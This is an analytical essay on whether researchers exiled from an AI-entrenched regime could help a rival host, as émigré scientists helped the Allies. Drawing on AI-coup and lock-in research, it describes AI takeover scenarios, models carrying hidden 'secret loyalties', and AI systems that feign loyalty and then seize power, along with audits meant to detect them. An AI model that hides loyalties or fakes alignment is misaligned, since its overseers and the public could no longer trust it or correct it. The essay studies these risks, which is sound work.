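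### What Europe offers displaced scientists

European governments have recently begun to recruit scientists from the United States, where budget cuts and political pressure have disrupted research. In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million package. Its main part was a new long-term grant from the European Research Council, which funds researchers of any nationality who work in Europe (Science|Business, *Extended European Research Council grants are centrepiece of €500 million Choose Europe*). *From the Erc 210 million for EU super-research grants* (Bruno, 2026) lists the terms as up to €7 million for each of 30 projects, paid over four to seven years.

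The council also offers up to €2 million extra to anyone who has to set up a new laboratory in Europe. In the first completed competition with this offer, which was for senior researchers, the council chose 13 people based outside Europe, nine of them in the United States, and seven used the extra money (European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants*). The year before, four winners had been based outside Europe. Applications from outside Europe had risen from 44 to 164 (The Brussels Times' *EU awards €838m in research grants*, 2026). In the council's 2026 competition for younger researchers, 21 of the 421 winners were moving to Europe, 20 of them from the United States (EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*).

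Aix-Marseille University in France set up Safe Place for Science, which the university's president describes as scientific asylum. The original plan was to spend up to €15 million over three years on about 15 researchers, or roughly €330,000 a year each, according to Fundit's *Safe Place For Science*. By January 2026 the university had received 600 applications and taken in 31 people. It funded 20 of them itself, and a national programme, Choose France, funded the other 11, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *First international researchers hosted at Aix-Marseille University* (2026). Toulouse started a similar scheme with ten places, according to the University of Toulouse's *Toulouse Welcomes U.S. Researchers Facing Unprecedented Challenges* (2026).

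These offers are decent for their intended purpose. Aix-Marseille's scheme is mainly for research on climate, the environment, health and society. A historian or an ecologist could do a lot with €330,000 a year. The European Research Council's grants are also open to computer scientists, and would suit AI research that needs little computing, such as theory or the study of small models.

None of the schemes could support frontier AI work. At the third-quarter rate, the four American companies spend about as much in six hours as the whole Choose Europe package is worth. The Horinger data centre cost about $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing. At that price, one of the €7 million grants would buy roughly the equivalent of 100 H100s, with nothing left for salaries or electricity. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000.

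## Whether a capable host would remain after AI entrenchment

In AI entrenchment, a ruler or group uses AI to hold power so firmly that elections, strikes, mutinies and coups can no longer remove them. Exiled researchers could help counter such a regime only if a country outside it were still able and willing to employ them.

### Six conditions that held for the Allies

Britain and the United States benefited from émigré scientists because several things were true at once:

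- **Scientists could leave.** Germany dismissed them and, until the war, mostly let them go.
- **A rival state lay outside the regime's reach.** No German bomber could get to Oak Ridge.
- **The rival had comparable resources.** The American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's.
- **It chose to use them.** Roosevelt promised to find the money in October 1941, after two years of hesitation.
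- **Human expertise was scarce.** Very few people could have designed a reactor or predicted how a bomb would behave.
- **There was time.** Twelve years passed between the first dismissals and the first atomic test.

Exiles can contribute nothing unless they can get out and a country will take them in. They can still contribute if the host is poorer or they have less time, but they will achieve less, as in wartime Britain.

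### How AI could keep a ruler in power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. A ruler could replace people with AI systems loyal only to him. Strikes would then lose their force, and he could eventually do without even the allies who helped him take power. The argument is about systems far more capable than today's, which could outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

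Davidson and his colleagues think very fast AI progress might let one country dominate all the others. A coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China later, could then give the coup's leaders effective control of the world. If a group seized only one state, outsiders could still stop it from making its rule permanent, unless governments had already bound themselves irreversibly to treaties against interference.

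In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years. Their clearest scenario assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution and let it defend itself. Their argument does not show that one country could do the same against strong rivals.

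Others treat permanent rule as a weakly supported idea or an unlikely outcome. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* admits that the blog's own case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the breakdown of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an improbable but very harmful outcome. The first possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is "Not much", in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up, and existing governments cope.

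These works are about coups, economic growth and government rather than exiled scientists, so any conclusion about exiles is an inference from them.

### Leaving a state that wants to keep its researchers

The Nazi government pushed out many of its scientists, but a regime that depended on AI would have good reason to keep the people who built the AI, at least while it needed them.

China already restricts foreign travel by some of its AI researchers, though this does not make it an example of AI entrenchment. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people for their importance to the country and not just seniority. The authorities also reportedly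 stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta.

In September the government tightened control further. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports new rules that allow exit bans on people thought to endanger "industrial or technological security", which analysts consider a very broad phrase. Some spouses and children of AI and chip executives now also need approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both accounts of the restrictions on AI staff rely on unnamed sources, and neither describes a complete ban. But researchers are much less likely to defect if their families can't travel.

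An entrenched regime could enforce such rules more thoroughly. Davidson and his colleagues expect loyal AI systems to make surveillance and the targeting of opponents much cheaper. The regime could use the same systems to watch for researchers preparing to leave.

If AI took over a regime's research, the regime might stop caring which researchers left. They could then go abroad, but their skills would be losing value everywhere. The exiles most useful to a host would come from a regime that repeated the Nazis' mistake and expelled people for their politics or descent while it still needed them. That could happen again, but a host can't plan on it.

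### Whether the rest of the world could keep up

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, examines whether the leader in AI could dominate through economic growth alone. Normally, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output to reinvest.

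In the article's model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so larger economies grow faster. An economy that starts with output Y₀ reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant. For example, a leader might start with 60 units of output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, with 40. When the leader has grown tenfold, to 600, the rest have reached only 100. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, the rest have not quite tripled, and the leader produces 98 per cent of the world's output.

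The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also draws the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the rest, and presents the administration's policies as groundwork for American dominance in AI.

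The model leaves out copying, which Forethought considers the most serious objection. A country that is behind can copy methods the leader had to discover. It can buy a chip or a robot and take it apart, train its own models on the output of the leader's models, or send spies. To outgrow everyone else, the leader would probably need a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. Democracies would find that hard, since their companies want to sell abroad and many citizens would object to impoverishing friendly countries. A small group that had seized power could forbid the sales.

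Exiles would be another way for knowledge to escape. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* doubted that leaks of any kind would be fast enough, and thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. People leak and spy at a human pace, so if AI compressed years of progress into months, their information would soon be out of date. By contrast, the physics that refugees learned in Berlin and Göttingen in the 1920s was still useful at Los Alamos.

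In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some simulations the follower caught up, because technology spread or the leader could not expand its capital quickly enough. In others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. The follower gained most by acting while the gap was small. Intervention generally had little effect once self-improving AI was driving the leader ahead, but the follower could delay or avoid dominance that came from the leader using AI more widely and reinvesting the profits.

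Sytsma's results suggest that exiles would be most useful early, before anyone could be sure that the regime was pulling away. The results can't show how useful exiles would be, because the model assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour. On that assumption, an exiled researcher would add no more to the host's workforce than extra copies of an AI system.

### AI that does research

AI companies report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which can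 do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. Writing a large share of the code also doesn't mean contributing a large share of the ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still required human intervention.

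*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found a more definite limit in an independent test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models may do better, but the agents failed at the kind of judgement a host would want from an experienced researcher.

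In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says American companies offer AI experts salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies would hardly do so if they could already replace their best researchers with software.

Partial automation may even make a good researcher more valuable. In a simple model, a project consists of steps that must all happen in turn, and AI does some of them instantly. If AI does 26 per cent of the work, the project goes 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, the project goes ten times as fast, and each hour of human work supports ten times as much research as before. But once AI does everything, people add nothing. (Anthropic's 26 per cent does not measure working time, so it can't be put into this formula to predict the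 company's speed.)

The value of exiles could therefore rise for several years and then fall very quickly. It would fall last in countries without the best AI, where people would still do work that machines did elsewhere. Those countries would also tend to have the least compute, which would limit what anyone there could do.

Exiles might also know less about the regime's work than the émigrés of the 1930s knew about German physics. Davidson and his colleagues point out that many AI researchers now need access to powerful models to do their jobs. If AI took over those jobs, a few leaders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and hide the systems' capabilities. A researcher who left after that could describe only the systems that people had worked on.

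### A middle-sized state, a leading power, or the whole world

The effect on the Allies' six conditions depends mainly on where entrenchment happens. The judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence above.

| Condition | One middle-sized state | A leading AI power, with a strong rival left | The whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can leave | Doubtful | Doubtful | They have nowhere free to go |
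| A rival lies outside the regime's reach | Yes | Yes, at first | No, or only other entrenched regimes |
| It has comparable resources | Yes, far greater ones | Depends on which power is entrenched | No free state does |
| It chooses to use the exiles | Uncertain | Likely | Only for another regime's purposes |
| Human expertise is scarce | Until AI can do the research | Until AI can do the research | Probably not |
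| There is time | Probably | Perhaps very little | No |

If a ruler entrenched himself in a country with an economy the size of Turkey's, the United States and China would still have far more compute than he had, and he would probably depend on foreign chips or models. Davidson and his colleagues note that a government that buys an AI system can't change its terms of service on its own authority, so a supplier could try to limit how the regime used it. Losing the supplier's support would probably harm the regime more than anything its exiled researchers could build.

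The main doubt in this case is whether other governments would act. They might tolerate a dictator who bought their products or let them use his military bases. They would also have many AI researchers of their own, so they would value the exiles chiefly for what they knew about the regime. The conditions most likely to fail are the freedom to leave and the host's willingness to help. Of these, AI would make only leaving much harder than it is under ordinary dictatorships.

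The closest parallel to the 1930s is a leading AI power that still has a strong rival. If China were the entrenched power, exiles could go to the United States, which has about seven times as much AI compute. China would be the obvious host for exiles from an entrenched United States, but it would have only about a seventh of the compute of the country they had left. Many of the best AI researchers in America began their careers in China, so some might go back. Walsh suggested that recent returns to China could prove to be "one way journeys". A powerful host can treat exiles very badly even when it needs them, as the Soviet Union did with scientists who fled there in the 1930s.

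Europe, Japan and other democracies might together offer an alternative host to China. They have too little compute to match the United States, but they control some of what it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese. Forethought observes that no single country could make advanced chips alone without a severe short-term loss of productivity. A coalition that kept the regime from controlling these companies could slow it while building its own data centres. The regime would have strong reason to prevent this by bargaining, threats or force.

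Lack of time is the most likely obstacle in this case. The United States needed about 45 months to get from Roosevelt's decision to a tested bomb, and Germany did not seriously compete. A rival of an AI-entrenched power might have to recruit the exiles, build data centres and train new models while falling further behind every month. Expertise might also stop being scarce before the exiles finished their work.

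Worldwide entrenchment would leave no free host. This could happen if one regime came to dominate the others, or if the major powers agreed to create a common authority that nobody could remove. Researchers who opposed the resulting regime could hide or refuse to work, but nobody with large amounts of compute would employ them against it. It is therefore almost true by definition that exiles could not do what the émigrés did under a single world regime.

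The world could also end up under several regimes, each secure at home and hostile to the others. Exiles from one could then work for another, perhaps with excellent equipment. They might help defeat the regime they had fled, but its victims would probably then live under another dictatorship.

### What exiles could still do for a weaker host

A host whose AI is weaker than a regime's can still learn something important from people who helped build the regime's systems. Frisch and Peierls changed British policy with a warning and a rough calculation when Britain had no means of producing a bomb. Exiled AI researchers could tell a government which capabilities to take seriously, which experiments had failed, and how much compute the regime's next system would need. Much of this takes years to learn and seldom appears in published papers.

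Exiles could be especially useful if the host already relied on AI from the country they had fled. Davidson and his colleagues warn that a developer could give its models secret loyalties, which the models would conceal until ordered to act. They recommend auditing models for such loyalties, and think the audits would be considerably easier for someone who knew how the developer had written the code and prepared the training data. Exiles who had worked for the developer could supply some of that knowledge. But if the regime's AI systems had inserted the loyalties without human help, those exiles might know nothing about them.

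Defence may also require much less than parity. A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands, and Britain tested its bomb in 1952 after a far smaller effort than the Manhattan Project. Several states outside any one entrenched power would already have such weapons. They would need exiles to advise them on protecting their command systems and power grids from attack by AI. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to give the people who secure critical systems early access to AI that finds flaws, so that they can fix the flaws before others exploit them. A weaker host could find and fix some flaws with models well behind the best.

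It is much less certain that deterrence would last. Davidson and his colleagues think that an AI project could one day apply more labour to military research and cyberattacks than the whole world does now. A regime with that advantage might find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. If it did, exiles could at best have delayed it. But a delay could be valuable because, according to Sytsma's results, a follower can still change the outcome while its gap with the leader is small.

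A regime may also damage its own research, as Germany did in 1933 and the Soviet Union did in the Great Purge. The Straits Times reports that China's travel restrictions could make it harder for AI companies to recruit and keep talent, and may lead ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers. A ruler who trusted nobody could go further and deny his own scientists access to the most powerful models, which would leave fewer people able to notice if the models were flawed. He could also lose power without anyone being freed. Davidson and his colleagues describe a coup that succeeds for a time, until the AI systems behind it, which had only pretended to be loyal, take power themselves.

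A rival can't rely on a regime to weaken itself by purging scientists, since the Soviet Union built a bomb despite its purges. AI could further reduce the damage, because the regime could replace some of the people it purged with software. The argument that purges weaken a regime is strongest before AI can do research by itself, when driving out a few hundred people could still set a country back by years.

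### Whose purposes the exiles would serve

A host that took in AI researchers would use them for its own ends. The United States ignored the Franck committee's request to demonstrate the bomb, and Britain kept the Polish codebreakers away from Bletchley Park. An entrenched regime's rivals might likewise want its former researchers to build commercial products, or weapons to use against someone else.

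If the host did want to compete at the frontier, the obvious model would be another Manhattan Project, with the best researchers and most of the country's compute in one secret programme. Davidson and his colleagues warn against such concentration unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. With only one project, no independent developer could check its systems, and a few officials could gain sole access to tools powerful enough for a coup. Davidson's group recommends oversight by legislators, courts and, ideally, allied governments, whereas Congress had little oversight of the Manhattan Project.

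Davidson and his colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a say in the use of the bomb, as one precedent for sharing control between countries. Exiled researchers could ask for a similar arrangement before handing over what they knew, but they would be in a poor position to insist because, like the refugees of the 1930s, they would depend on the host for their work and their right to stay.

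A host that wins the war does not necessarily restore freedom in the exiles' home country. Germany's defeat allowed democracy to return in the west, but the Soviet Union imposed a new dictatorship in the east. Poland, whose codebreakers had given Britain its start on Enigma, also came under Soviet control. The Allies had gone to war over the invasion of Poland, but by 1945 Soviet troops occupied the country, and neither Britain nor the United States was willing to fight to remove them.
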